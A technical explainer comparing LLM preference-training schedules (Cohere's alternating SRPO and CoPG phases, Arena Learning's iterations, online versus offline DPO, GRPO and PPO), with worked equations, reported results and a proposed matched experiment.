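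Polishing began with supervised fine-tuning. For each prompt, Cohere generated four responses and trained on the one a reward model ranked highest. It then alternated between offline preference training and online reinforcement learning, an approach it calls "ping-pong", until human preference for the model stopped improving. The offline phases used a loss called SRPO instead of DPO, and the online phases used one called CoPG instead of PPO.

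### The SRPO loss

SRPO stands for self-improving robust preference optimisation. It trains a policy $\pi$ that writes a response $y_1$ and a second policy $\pi_\dagger$ that reads the response and writes a revision $y_2$. With $P(y_2\succ y_1\mid x)$ as the probability that a judge prefers the revision, the objective is

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\pi_\dagger}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[P(y_2\succ y_1\mid x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\dagger\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big]$$

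The reviser learns to improve on the writer's responses, and the writer learns to produce responses that the reviser can't improve.

For a given first response, the reviser's problem has the same form as the standard objective, with $P$ in place of the reward. Its solution therefore has the same form too:

$$\pi_\dagger^*(y_2\mid x,y_1)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x,y_1)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{P(y_2\succ y_1\mid x)}{\beta}\Big)$$

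Putting this back into the objective and solving for the writer gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi_\dagger^*(y\mid x,y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x,y)}$$

The fraction is large when the reviser tends to return responses unchanged. For example, suppose there are only two possible responses, A and B, the reference model gives them equal probability, judges prefer A to B 80% of the time, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The writer then produces A about 95% of the time, and the reviser returns A about 95% of the time whichever response it reads.

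Neither solution depends on which model wrote the responses in the training pairs. *Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimization* (2024), which introduced the method, contrasts this with DPO and IPO, whose solutions may change with the source of the pairs. This independence should suit an alternating schedule, since every online phase moves the model further from any pairs collected earlier. But it holds exactly only for the ideal solution. In the paper's small example, with finite data, the learned policy still changed slightly when the sampling changed.

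Cohere also averages each response's log-probability over its tokens, rather than summing it, to control for differences in length. When it trained the initial instruction-following model, it compared SRPO with DPO, IPO and another offline method, SLiC, and found that SRPO did best across its evaluations, but it gives no scores.

### The CoPG loss

CoPG, or contrastive policy gradient, optimises the standard objective of reward minus a KL penalty. It uses the same rearrangement as DPO. At the optimum, $R(x,y)-\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ equals $\beta\log Z(x)$, which is the same for every response to a prompt. CoPG penalises any difference in this quantity between responses. With two responses per prompt, the number Cohere used in polishing, the loss is

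$$\ell=\big(R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_2)-\beta m\big)^2$$

where $m$ is the margin from the DPO loss, with $y_1$ in place of the chosen response. With more responses, the loss adds up the squares for every pair and divides by one less than the number of responses.

The CoPG loss sets a target margin for each pair. If $\beta$ is 0.1, a reward gap of 1 gives a target of 10, and a gap of 0.1 gives a target of 1. DPO treats the two pairs alike. On a fixed pair, though, CoPG shares one of DPO's weaknesses. With a reward gap of 1, policies A and B in the earlier table would both have a CoPG loss of zero, even though policy B had made the good answer less likely.

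CoPG can train on responses from any source. When they come from the current policy, it is equivalent to the policy-gradient method RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others, or with the other response's reward when there are only two. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which uses CoPG for a different purpose, lists CoPG's practical advantages over PPO: it treats the whole response as one action, needs no value network, uses less memory and is less sensitive to its settings.

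CoPG also works offline, so Cohere could have used it in both kinds of phase. Comparing that schedule with its actual one would have shown whether changing the loss between phases matters, or whether only the switch between fixed and fresh data does.

### Pairs, filters and regularisers

For the offline phases, Cohere chose the response with the highest reward-model score and rejected the one with the lowest. It dropped prompts whose responses had a low average score. It also added pairs from three areas where a direct check was possible:

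| Area | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Follows every instruction | Fails at least one |
| Mathematics | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
| Code | Passes all unit tests | Fails the tests |

The same reward model labels the general offline pairs and selects the responses for the supervised step, and the report describes no other learned judge for the online phases. Alternating between SRPO and CoPG therefore does not add a second learned judge. If the reward model overrates confident or heavily formatted answers, both the offline and online phases will favour them.

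The pairs based on direct checks could correct some of these errors, but Cohere removed any pair in which the reward model scored the rejected response above the chosen one. This filter protects against faulty checks, such as weak unit tests, but it also discards pairs where the check was right and the reward model was wrong, which are the most useful for training the policy.

In the online phases, Cohere used two regularisers in addition to CoPG's KL penalty. One is an L2 penalty that pulls the model towards the reference policy. The other is a supervised loss on a high-quality part of the post-training data, so the model keeps training on good responses while it is optimised for reward.

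### What polishing achieved

Cohere charts the model's win rate against GPT-4o after each ping-pong phase. A pool of language models judged the responses on the English version of mArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts. Cohere reports that the method reached high win rates and made training more stable, because a regression in one phase is "likely to be corrected by the next one". A second chart compares the polished model with the merged model it started from. Some areas improved significantly, human preference most of all, and some scores exceeded those of the specialists.

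The human evaluation results are more reliable. Annotators compared the model, before and after polishing, with GPT-4o. The win rates below count a tie as half a win.

| Prompts | Number | Before (%) | After (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 350 | 43.2 | 50.4 | 7.2 |
| Reasoning | 150 | 41.4 | 51.4 | 10.0 |
| Code | 300 | 30.0 | 46.8 | 16.8 |

If each prompt was judged once, the standard errors of these gains would be at most about 4, 6 and 4 points. The gain in code is therefore much larger than noise would likely produce, but the other two are less certain.

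These gains come from polishing as a whole, including the supervised step, which may account for a good part of them. Cohere found separately that a few gentle supervised updates after merging brought many scores back to the specialists' level or above it. Code scores fell most in merging and rose most in polishing, as one would expect if polishing partly repaired the losses from merging.

The move to online training may account for another part of the improvement. The specialists' preference training appears to have been offline, so polishing would have been the model's first substantial online reinforcement learning. Lanchantin and colleagues saw a large gain from moving to online training without any alternation. Cohere reports no polishing run that used only SRPO or only CoPG, so its results don't show how much alternating between them added.

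The claim about corrected regressions has a similar problem. Even if the phases did nothing and the scores varied only at random, a fall would be followed by a rise two times out of three, because a score that has just fallen is more likely to be unusually low. If the model was improving overall, recoveries would be more common still. A larger recovery after switching methods than after running another phase of the same method would be evidence of real correction.

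### Arena Learning's three iterations

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2024) used a longer cycle in *Arena Learning*. They trained WizardLM-β in three iterations, each with a supervised stage (S), then a DPO stage (D), then a PPO stage (R), so the full schedule is S-D-R-S-D-R-S-D-R.

The data come from simulated battles, modelled on the public Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. In the simulated version, Llama 3 70B scores both answers to a prompt from 1 to 10, then scores them again with their positions swapped to reduce any bias towards the first. The 7-billion-parameter version of WizardLM-β competed against Command R+, Qwen1.5-72B-Chat and OpenChat-3.5.

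Luo and colleagues divided 276,000 prompts into nine parts, one for each stage. For the supervised stage, they compared their model's answers with those of other models and trained it on the winning answer wherever it had clearly lost. They then compared the new model's answers with the other models' on the next part of the data, and used the winning and losing answers as DPO pairs. They repeated the comparison with the DPO model on the part after that, and used the results to train a new reward model for PPO. The next iteration began with comparisons using the PPO model, and each stage added its new data to the data from earlier stages of the same kind.

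The paper tabulates Elo ratings after every stage of the first iteration, measured on WizardArena, a test set that Luo and colleagues built themselves. The last two columns come from a second run of the same iteration with stronger opponents: GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and WizardLM-2.

| Stage of iteration 1 | Elo, usual opponents | Gain | Elo, stronger opponents | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 871 | – | 871 | – |
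| Supervised | 1117 | 246 | 1164 | 293 |
| DPO | 1187 | 70 | 1232 | 68 |
| PPO | 1214 | 27 | 1266 | 34 |

The supervised stage produced the largest gain in both runs. With the usual opponents, it contributed 72% of the improvement, DPO 20% and PPO 8%. These shares don't rank the methods fairly, because each stage started where the last one ended and the initial model had trained on only 10,000 examples. The supervised stage also trained the model on answers from much stronger models, so it had the most room for improvement.

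Luo and colleagues give the exact contribution of each stage only for the first iteration. For the second and third, they chart the stages separately but tabulate only the totals. The larger model in this table is based on Mixtral-8x22B.

| After iteration | 7B, Elo | 8x22B, Elo | 7B, Arena-Hard | 7B, AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 871 | 889 | 5.2 | 8.2 |
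| 1 | 1214 | 1318 | 19.8 | 25.1 |
| 2 | 1246 | 1332 | 26.3 | 29.9 |
| 3 | 1274 | 1349 | 31.5 | 34.2 |

The three stages of the second iteration together added 32 points to the smaller model's rating, less than half of what DPO alone added in the first. A 32-point lead corresponds to winning about 55% of the time. The same Llama model judged both the training battles and WizardArena, but scores on the two public benchmarks also rose in every iteration, so the improvement was not limited to evaluations by that model.

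The data also changed between iterations. As the model improved, it lost fewer battles, and the number of new supervised examples fell from 14,600 to 11,300 and then 7,800, even though Luo and colleagues had relaxed the threshold for a clear loss. The model's own answers made up 6% of the chosen responses in the first DPO stage and 14% in the third. The rest came from its opponents, which means that much of the schedule consists of learning from other models.

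Stronger opponents helped about as much as two extra iterations. One iteration with the stronger opponents reached 1266, while three iterations with the usual ones reached 1274. Luo and colleagues also varied how they selected data and how many opponents they used, but did not compare the cycle with three iterations of a single method.

### Different errors in the two kinds of stage

The simplest argument for alternation is that each kind of stage catches errors that the other misses. Offline training can't correct a fault that appeared after the pairs were collected. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, notes that data from the current policy expose ranking failures that are less visible in fixed comparisons. Online training learns only from what the policy writes, so it gets few examples of good answers that the policy rarely produces. If a good kind of answer has a probability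 of one in a thousand, two samples for each of 1,000 prompts will contain it about twice. An offline dataset can include it in as many pairs as the developer wants.

Most of this difference comes from the data rather than the loss. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, DPO and CoPG have the same optimum, so they would make the same errors given unlimited data and training. SRPO, by contrast, uses the probability of winning, which can't exceed 1, so before rescaling it can multiply a response's probability under the reviser by at most $\exp(1/\beta)$. The corresponding factor for CoPG is $\exp(R/\beta)$, which keeps growing with the score. An SRPO phase could therefore limit the effect of extreme scores from the reward model.

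The two losses also have different optima, so each phase may partly reverse the previous phase's changes to the policy. The finished model will therefore depend on which phase comes last.

A developer could test this explanation by sorting the model's failures on held-out prompts by type after every phase. The explanation would gain support if offline phases kept fixing one set of failures and online phases another, and if two consecutive phases of the same kind left most of the failures that the other kind fixes unchanged. It would be wrong if both kinds of phase fixed the same failures.

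### Fixed pairs as an anchor

Alternating between the stages might also limit overoptimisation and loss of variety. The continued policies in Wolf and colleagues' test never recovered from these problems. Offline pairs don't change as the policy drifts, and they can include good responses that the policy no longer generates.

If the fixed offline data act as an anchor, several measurements should show it. During an online phase, the reward model's score should rise faster than an independent judge's. In the offline phase that follows, the gap between the two scores should narrow without a fall in the judge's score, and repeated samples for one prompt should become more varied. The benefit should also shrink if the developer replaces the fixed pairs with new ones sampled from the drifted policy; if it doesn't, the benefit came from something other than the fixed data.

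A DPO or SRPO phase between two online phases is best judged by the score after the second online phase, because a lead measured straight after the offline phase may not last. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared stronger and weaker supervised checkpoints and found that the stronger one's lead could shrink, disappear or reverse after identical reinforcement learning. That result concerns supervised training, but the same caution applies to DPO and SRPO.

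For Command A, Cohere used the reward model to choose most of the anchor's pairs, so the anchor probably shares the reward model's biases. The L2 penalty and the supervised loss also anchored the policy. Cohere kept its code specialist's CoPG training stable by mixing in supervised steps and averaging the trained weights with the parent model's. Both methods are simpler than adding an offline phase, so a developer worried mainly about drift could try them first.

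### Newer comparisons for the reward model

Arena Learning trains the reward model for the next PPO stage on comparisons from the DPO model's battles. The reward model therefore learns from responses similar to those it will score. Each change of method also shifts the policy's responses in a new way, so the resulting comparisons may contain information that comparisons from another PPO stage would lack.

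If this explanation is right, the reward model's accuracy on the current policy's responses should fall after each stage and recover when the developer retrains it. Keeping the original reward model should remove most of the benefit of alternating. These results alone would not favour D-R-D-R over R-R-R, because the developer can retrain the reward model in R-R-R too. The developer would also need to find that comparisons from the DPO checkpoint produce a better reward model than the same number from a reinforcement-learning checkpoint. The explanation doesn't seem to fit Command A, whose report describes no retraining of the reward model between phases of polishing.

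### The case for fresh data alone

A simpler possible explanation than any of these is that another round on fresh data would have helped as much, whichever method the developer used. Every phase of an alternating schedule adds training, and most add new responses. Cohere also continued until preference stopped rising, which would have favoured any schedule that was still improving. The studies of repeated DPO and repeated reinforcement learning described earlier found gains over several rounds of the same method.

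The Arena Learning results fit this rival explanation well. Training the first supervised model on selected battles instead of all of them raised its rating by 70 points, as much as the whole DPO stage added. Using better opponents nearly made up for running two fewer iterations. In both cases, changing the data made a large difference while the method stayed the same.

If the simpler rival explanation is right, D-D-D-D or R-R-R-R should match D-R-D-R given the same prompts, labels and amount of training. Neither Cohere nor Luo and colleagues ran that comparison, so for now the simpler explanation is the better default.

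*Large Language Model Post-Training* places online preference optimisation between offline preference training and full reinforcement learning, because it keeps the preference loss but uses responses from the current model. Semi-online DPO combines these two features in one stage, and it nearly matched online DPO on AlpacaEval in Lanchantin and colleagues' runs. A developer could save compute by starting with semi-online DPO and adding a separate reinforcement-learning stage only if it improves the results.

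## Comparing schedules in controlled experiments

To learn whether alternating between methods helps, a developer has to compare it with several rounds of one method under the same conditions, which Cohere did not do for Command A. Published results rarely allow this comparison, because teams that use different schedules usually also use different prompts, responses, labellers, numbers of samples and amounts of compute, and their models end up at different distances from the starting model. Any of these differences can make the worse schedule look better.

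### Differences that produce a false winner

The choice of training prompts alone can reverse the result of a comparison. Ivison and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with DPO and with PPO, which averaged 64.1 and 65.8 respectively across their tests. When they replaced some of PPO's training prompts with mathematics and coding ones, its average fell to 58.9, about five points below DPO's.

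Comparisons between methods can also mislead when only one method trains on fresh responses from the model. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B to give safe answers. PPO, which generates new responses during training, made 99.6% of the model's answers safe, compared with 71.8% for DPO on an existing dataset. Four rounds of DPO on the model's own responses, labelled by a reward model, reached 99.9%.

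The choice of labeller also matters. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, three rounds of DPO scored higher than offline DPO on AlpacaEval when one reward model labelled the preferences, and lower when another did.

A schedule can also score higher because it samples more responses per prompt. If the scores of the responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution, the best of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 16 is 1.77 above it. A team that samples 16 responses and picks the best therefore trains on better responses than one that samples two, whichever loss function it uses. In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs, GRPO scored 55.7% on the Math500 test with four responses per prompt and 58.1% with eight. Online DPO scored 58.7%, so its lead over GRPO was 3.0 points with GRPO at four responses and 0.6 points with GRPO at eight.

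Comparisons of compute should include the effort spent on tuning, because tuning can change which method scores higher. Xu and colleagues trained a 34-billion-parameter coding model and counted a problem as solved if one of five programs passed its tests. On introductory problems, their first PPO configuration solved 18.0%, below both the supervised model (38.6%) and iterative DPO (34.2%). They then normalised the advantages, enlarged the batch and let the reference policy slowly follow the trained one. These changes raised PPO to 44.4%, reversing its ranking against iterative DPO.

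The last difference is how far each model has moved from its starting point. On the invented overoptimisation curve used earlier, a run that stops at a KL divergence of 25 has a gold score of 0.70, while a run that continues to 225 has a gold score of 0.44, even if both use the same method. The proxy reward model would give the longer run the higher score.

### How GRPO works

Lanchantin and colleagues removed many of these differences by training the same model offline, semi-online and online. They used GRPO, a simpler variant of PPO, for reinforcement learning.

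PPO trains a value network to predict how much reward a response will earn, and reinforces responses that do better than predicted. GRPO replaces the prediction with the average reward of several responses to the same prompt. With $N$ responses, the advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}r_j$$

Suppose two of eight answers to a mathematics problem are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward, which is 0.25 here, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. Training raises the probability of every token in the correct answers and lowers it in the wrong ones, in proportion to the advantage. If six of the eight were correct, each correct answer would have an advantage of only 0.25, so training reinforces a correct answer more strongly when correct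 answers are rare.

The full loss also multiplies each token's advantage by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that sampled it, and clips that ratio near 1. This allows several updates on one batch. Lanchantin and colleagues generated new responses for every update, so they could leave the ratio out. They also dropped the original version's division by response length, which made training less stable.

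GRPO and DPO are closer than their formulas suggest. Take a group of two responses, with rewards $r_w$ and $r_l$, and let $g=\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$ be the direction that makes the better one more likely and the worse one less likely. Before any KL penalty, the two updates are

$$\text{GRPO: }\tfrac{1}{2}(r_w-r_l)\,g\qquad\qquad\text{DPO: }\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,g$$

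where $m$ is the DPO margin. The direction is the same and only the weight differs. GRPO gives equal weight to equal reward gaps throughout training, and relies on a separate KL penalty to limit movement. DPO reduces the weight as the margin grows. If both methods train on the same fresh pairs, there is no strong reason to expect very different models.

### The same model at different refresh intervals

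Lanchantin and colleagues started every run from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For the mathematics task, they used about 260,000 problems and checked the final answers with a program. For DPO, they randomly picked one correct and one wrong response per problem and skipped any problem without both. For the open-ended task, they used the 1,000 ChatGPT prompts described earlier and a reward model with 8 billion parameters.

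As before, $s$ is the number of updates between refreshes. These are the percentages of correct answers on the mathematics tests:

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

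The open-ended runs produced separate models, which two GPT-4 models judged:

| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=10$ | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=5$ | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
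| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

(The paper's own table appears to swap the two middle columns. The order here agrees with a later table in the same paper.)

Averaged over the four open-ended scores, online DPO beat offline DPO by 21.8 points and GRPO by 3.2. On the three mathematics tests, the average gaps were 4.1 and 0.2. In these runs, fresh data mattered far more than the choice of loss. On mathematics, refreshing the responses every 100 updates ($s=100$) worked as well as refreshing them at every update, and it lets the developer generate responses in parallel with training. On the open-ended task, $s=100$ made training too unstable.

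Lanchantin and colleagues also changed the loss on the mathematics task. They paired every correct response with every wrong one, combined the DPO and GRPO losses, and added a term that raises the probability of the chosen response, as Meta had done for Llama 3. None of these changes made a substantial difference.

The offline deficit may partly reflect training on less varied responses, as well as older ones. Each batch held 32 of the 1,000 open-ended prompts, so 1,500 updates went through the prompts about 48 times. The offline run reused one set of responses on every pass, while the online run generated a new set each time. To separate the effects of variety and recency, a developer could sample 48 sets of responses from the starting model in advance and train offline on all of them.

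In the mathematics runs, semi-online and online DPO also updated the reference policy, while offline DPO and GRPO kept it fixed, so the reference may explain part of that smaller gap. It can't explain the gap on open-ended tasks, where every run used a fixed reference. GRPO's KL weight was 10 to 100 times lower than DPO's, so the two differ in more than their loss. The reported error estimates for the mathematics tests come from repeated answers by each finished model, so they exclude variation between training runs.

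Training on open-ended tasks lowered the model's Math500 score from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on mathematics afterwards raised it to 54.7%, and the model scored 71.9% on AlpacaEval with GPT-4o as judge. The opposite order gave 33.3% on Math500 and 78.8% on AlpacaEval, while mixing both tasks in one run gave 57.3% and 65.6%. The schedule with the highest AlpacaEval score had the lowest Math500 score, so a comparison on AlpacaEval alone would have missed the loss in mathematics.

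### PPO against DPO in 2024

The comparisons that shaped the debate between PPO and DPO are older, and mostly used models of the Llama 2 generation. In April 2024, Xu and colleagues concluded that PPO was consistently better. Part of their case is theoretical. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, the reference policy gives the first two a probability of 50% each and the third zero, and the only training pair prefers the first to the second. If $a$ and $b$ are the trained policy's probabilities for the first two, the DPO loss is

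$$\log\left(1+\left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

The loss reaches its minimum whenever $b=0$, even if the policy gives the first response a probability of 10% and the third, which no labeller has seen, 90%. PPO's KL penalty rules this out because the reference gives the third response zero probability. Real language models almost never assign a probability of exactly zero, so this is an extreme case of the problem with policy B in the earlier table. Fresh data can fix this problem, because once the model starts producing the third response, a new round of sampling will include it and a labeller can reject it.

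Their code results are stronger evidence against repeated DPO, because unit tests supplied nearly perfect feedback and iterative DPO still did worse than supervised training alone. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. The last row covers a harder set of problems and is scored differently. The model writes 1,000 programs for each problem, and only ten, chosen with the help of public tests, are run on the hidden tests.

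| Task and model | Supervised | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS introductory, 7B | 30.0 | 20.9 | 29.4 |
| APPS introductory, 13B | 33.7 | 33.0 | 36.4 |
| APPS introductory, 34B | 38.6 | 34.2 | 44.4 |
| CodeContests, 34B | 15.2 | 3.2 | 22.4 |

Lanchantin and colleagues later found that online DPO matched reinforcement learning on mathematics, where the feedback is just as clear. Differences in the training data are one likely reason for the disagreement. For APPS, Xu and colleagues sampled five programs per problem and, when all five failed, used a solution from the dataset as the chosen response, so on the hardest problems DPO trained on code the model would not have written. Lanchantin and colleagues skipped such problems and refreshed the responses at least every 100 updates. Repeating the code experiment with semi-online DPO would test this explanation.

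On ordinary dialogue, iterative training narrowed the gap between DPO and PPO. GPT-4 preferred PPO to offline DPO by 42% to 30%, and to iterative DPO by 36% to 28%; the rest were ties. In the safety test, iterative DPO matched PPO on safety but was rated far less helpful, scoring −2.96 against PPO's 4.47 on the evaluation model's scale.

In June 2024, Ivison and colleagues found that PPO outperformed DPO by an average of 0.7 points, a statistically significant difference. PPO scored 2.9 points higher in coding and 2.3 higher in safety, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. Its average lead ranged from 0.1 to 1.2 points across the five datasets. The choice of data had a much larger effect, with DPO models trained on 14 different datasets averaging from 51.5 to 61.0. Because only PPO had fresh responses, the study shows what each method can achieve with a fixed number of labels, not the effect of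 the loss alone.

### DPO's implicit reward as a labeller

A developer who repeats DPO needs a way to label each round's responses. The DPO model's implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, can score any response, so a separate reward model may seem unnecessary.

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained explicit and implicit reward models on the same comparisons, using three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, and measured how often each preferred the right response. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the two were about equal, with the explicit reward model ahead in 52% of the experiments. On other datasets, it was ahead in over 90%. Across five kinds of distribution shift, the implicit reward model's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

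The shift could be in the prompts or in the responses. Repeated training involves both when each round uses new prompts, because the model that writes the responses has also changed. Lin and colleagues therefore ran iterative DPO on Gemma-2B, an instruction-tuned model with 2 billion parameters, and changed only the labeller. These are its length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval:

| Labeller | Starting model | After offline DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 |
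|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward model | 5.88 | 10.09 | 13.56 | 13.86 |
| Implicit DPO reward | 5.88 | 10.09 | 11.02 | 11.13 |

The test is well matched because both labellers had learned from the same dataset and both schedules continued from the same DPO model. The final gap is only 2.7 points, or about 1.7 standard errors on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts if the two results are treated as independent. The true standard error is smaller because both models answered the same prompts, but the result still comes from one small model.

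The accuracy results are the firmer evidence, and they matter for choosing a schedule. A D-D-D-D schedule in which the model labels its own responses differs from an R-R-R-R schedule with a separate reward model in both labeller and loss. If the R-R-R-R schedule performs better, the better labeller may be the whole reason, and the developer could get the same benefit by using the reward model to label responses for DPO.

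### Later evidence for and against online training

Later studies have tested both parts of the claim that freshness matters more than the choice of loss. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes on school mathematics problems with shared code and settings. The scores below are percentages on GSM8K. SimPO is the DPO variant without a reference policy.

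| Training | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 75.8 |
| Supervised | 54.4 | 76.4 |
| Offline DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 |
| Offline SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 |
| Online GRPO | 58.0 | not run |

Li estimates that online training gains about 9 points over offline training, and that the choice of loss makes a difference of about 1 point. The first figure is the gap between GRPO and DPO at 1.5B, which differ in their loss as well as in whether training is online. The second figure looks too low. Although none of the 19 DPO variants that Li tested significantly beat the original, SimPO scored 11.5 points below it, and at 7B four offline losses ranged from 80.2% to 85.8%. SimPO's rank also reversed between 1.5B and 7B, which is a reason not to choose a loss from small experiments. The differences were confined to the trained task, since at 1.5B all five methods scored within 0.54 points of one another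 on harder mathematics problems.

*CroCo* (2026) tests more cleanly whether it matters who wrote the responses. It compares DPO training of EuroLLM-9B on pairs of its own responses with training on pairs written by another model, aya-3B, keeping everything else unchanged. EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of 14 settings when trained on its own responses. Training on aya-3B's responses raised scores by at most 1.7 points, and often left them flat or slightly lower. *CroCo* attributes the difference to the source of the responses rather than their quality, but aya-3B is a smaller model and may have written worse ones.

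The strongest recent case for offline training comes from deep-research agents, which search the web over many steps to answer a question. Training them online is expensive because every attempt calls paid search services. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *OffSeeker* that 50 steps of GRPO cost about $350 in search fees and that each step took 20 to 30 minutes. They trained their own 8-billion-parameter agent entirely offline, first on 33,000 demonstrations from stronger models and then on 21,000 DPO pairs. The table compares it with WebExplorer-8B, another team's agent of the same size whose training included online reinforcement learning.

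| Test | OffSeeker, supervised | OffSeeker, then DPO | WebExplorer-8B, online |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 |
| BrowseComp | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

Each agent leads on three tests, so offline training can produce a competitive agent. The broader claim in the paper's subtitle, that online reinforcement learning "is not all you need", is true but easy to misread. The two agents had different training data, and Zhou and colleagues ran GRPO only briefly, to test its cost. They did not test whether the OffSeeker model would gain more from further offline training or from online training.

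Their results table does include such before-and-after scores for other agents. Online reinforcement learning raised the scores of the 30-billion-parameter WebSailor-v2 by 7 to 16 points on four tests, but changed those of DeepDive-9B by only −0.6 to 3.0 points on three. The benefit evidently varies a lot, and OffSeeker might have gained from online training too.

The offline agent had no search costs during training, but collecting its demonstrations required live searches. Zhou and colleagues measured an average of 11.2 tool calls per question on a sample of their tasks, and their price was $1 per 1,000 searches. At those rates, collecting 33,000 demonstrations would cost about $370 if every call were a search, but other teams can reuse the demonstrations.

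OffSeeker is also more consistent with the other evidence than its title suggests. The supervised model wrote the responses for the DPO pairs, so they were on-policy when DPO began. The demonstrations came from stronger models, which could show the agent behaviour it was unlikely to discover alone. *Large Language Model Post-Training* states that online preference training is still limited by what the model produces. Fresh responses are most useful for correcting what a model already does, while teaching it something it can't yet do works best with outside demonstrations.

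### A matched test of three schedules

None of these studies compares D-D-D-D, R-R-R-R and D-R-D-R. A fair test would give all three the same labels, samples and compute. The sizes in this design are only examples:

| Factor | Setting for every schedule |
|---|---|
| Starting model | The same SFT checkpoint |
| Prompts | The same 40,000, split into four rounds in the same order |
| Samples | Eight responses per prompt, 320,000 in total |
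| Freshness | New responses for every update |
| Labels | 5,000 comparisons per round, used to retrain the reward model |
| Loss | GRPO on all eight responses, or DPO on four pairs made from them |
| Reference | The SFT model throughout |
| Tuning | The same number of trial runs, on separate prompts |

Retraining the reward model between rounds matters because, with a frozen reward model and a fixed reference, R-R-R-R would be little more than one long R stage. All three schedules can share the first reward model, but after that each needs new comparisons drawn from its own latest responses.

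DPO normally trains on two responses per prompt, so it would use less compute than GRPO. Pairing the best response with the worst, the second best with the second worst, and so on lets both methods train on all eight responses. Some pairs will contain responses of similar quality, but Lanchantin and colleagues' experiment with extra pairs suggests this should not hurt DPO much. The developer should still record the GPU hours for sampling, scoring and training, and check that the totals are close.

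Two more schedules would make the result easier to interpret. The first is R-D-R-D. D-R-D-R ends with reinforcement learning and D-D-D-D does not, so a difference between them might come only from the last stage, and R-D-R-D would test that. The second is a version of D-R-D-R whose DPO stages use responses sampled once at the start of the round, as in most real alternating schedules. If only this version beats the repeated schedules, the benefit comes from mixing fixed and fresh data, not from switching the loss. The right control would then be D-D-D-D with the same fixed responses.

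After each round, the developer should record every model's KL divergence from the SFT model, and compare scores at similar divergences as well as at the end of training. People, or a model unrelated to the reward model, should do the final judging, using prompts that were not used to choose checkpoints. A team could first try out the whole design cheaply with a gold reward model in place of human labellers, as Wolf and colleagues did for repeated reinforcement learning.

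### How large a difference has to be

Suppose the judges compare each model's answers with a fixed baseline's on $n$ prompts. If the true win rate is $p$, the standard error of the measured one is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error of a win rate near 50% measured on 800 prompts is $\sqrt{0.25/800}$, or about 1.8 points. The standard error of the difference between two independent win rates is $\sqrt2$ times larger, about 2.5 points. Two schedules' win rates therefore have to differ by 1.96 times that, about 5 points, to be significantly different at the 95% level. If one schedule scores 52% and another 49%, the difference gives little reason to prefer the first.

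Other features of the test raise or lower this threshold:

| Test on 800 prompts per model | Difference needed, in points |
|---|---|
| Two independent win rates | 4.9 |
| The same prompts for both, with results correlated at 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Three schedules, corrected for three comparisons | 6.0 |
| Independent win rates, one training run each, runs varying by 2 points | 7.4 |
| The same, averaged over three training runs each | 5.9 |

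Evaluating the schedules on the same prompts makes them easier to compare, because a hard prompt then lowers all their scores together. The developer has to analyse the results prompt by prompt to benefit from this, since overall win rates don't show how the scores are correlated.

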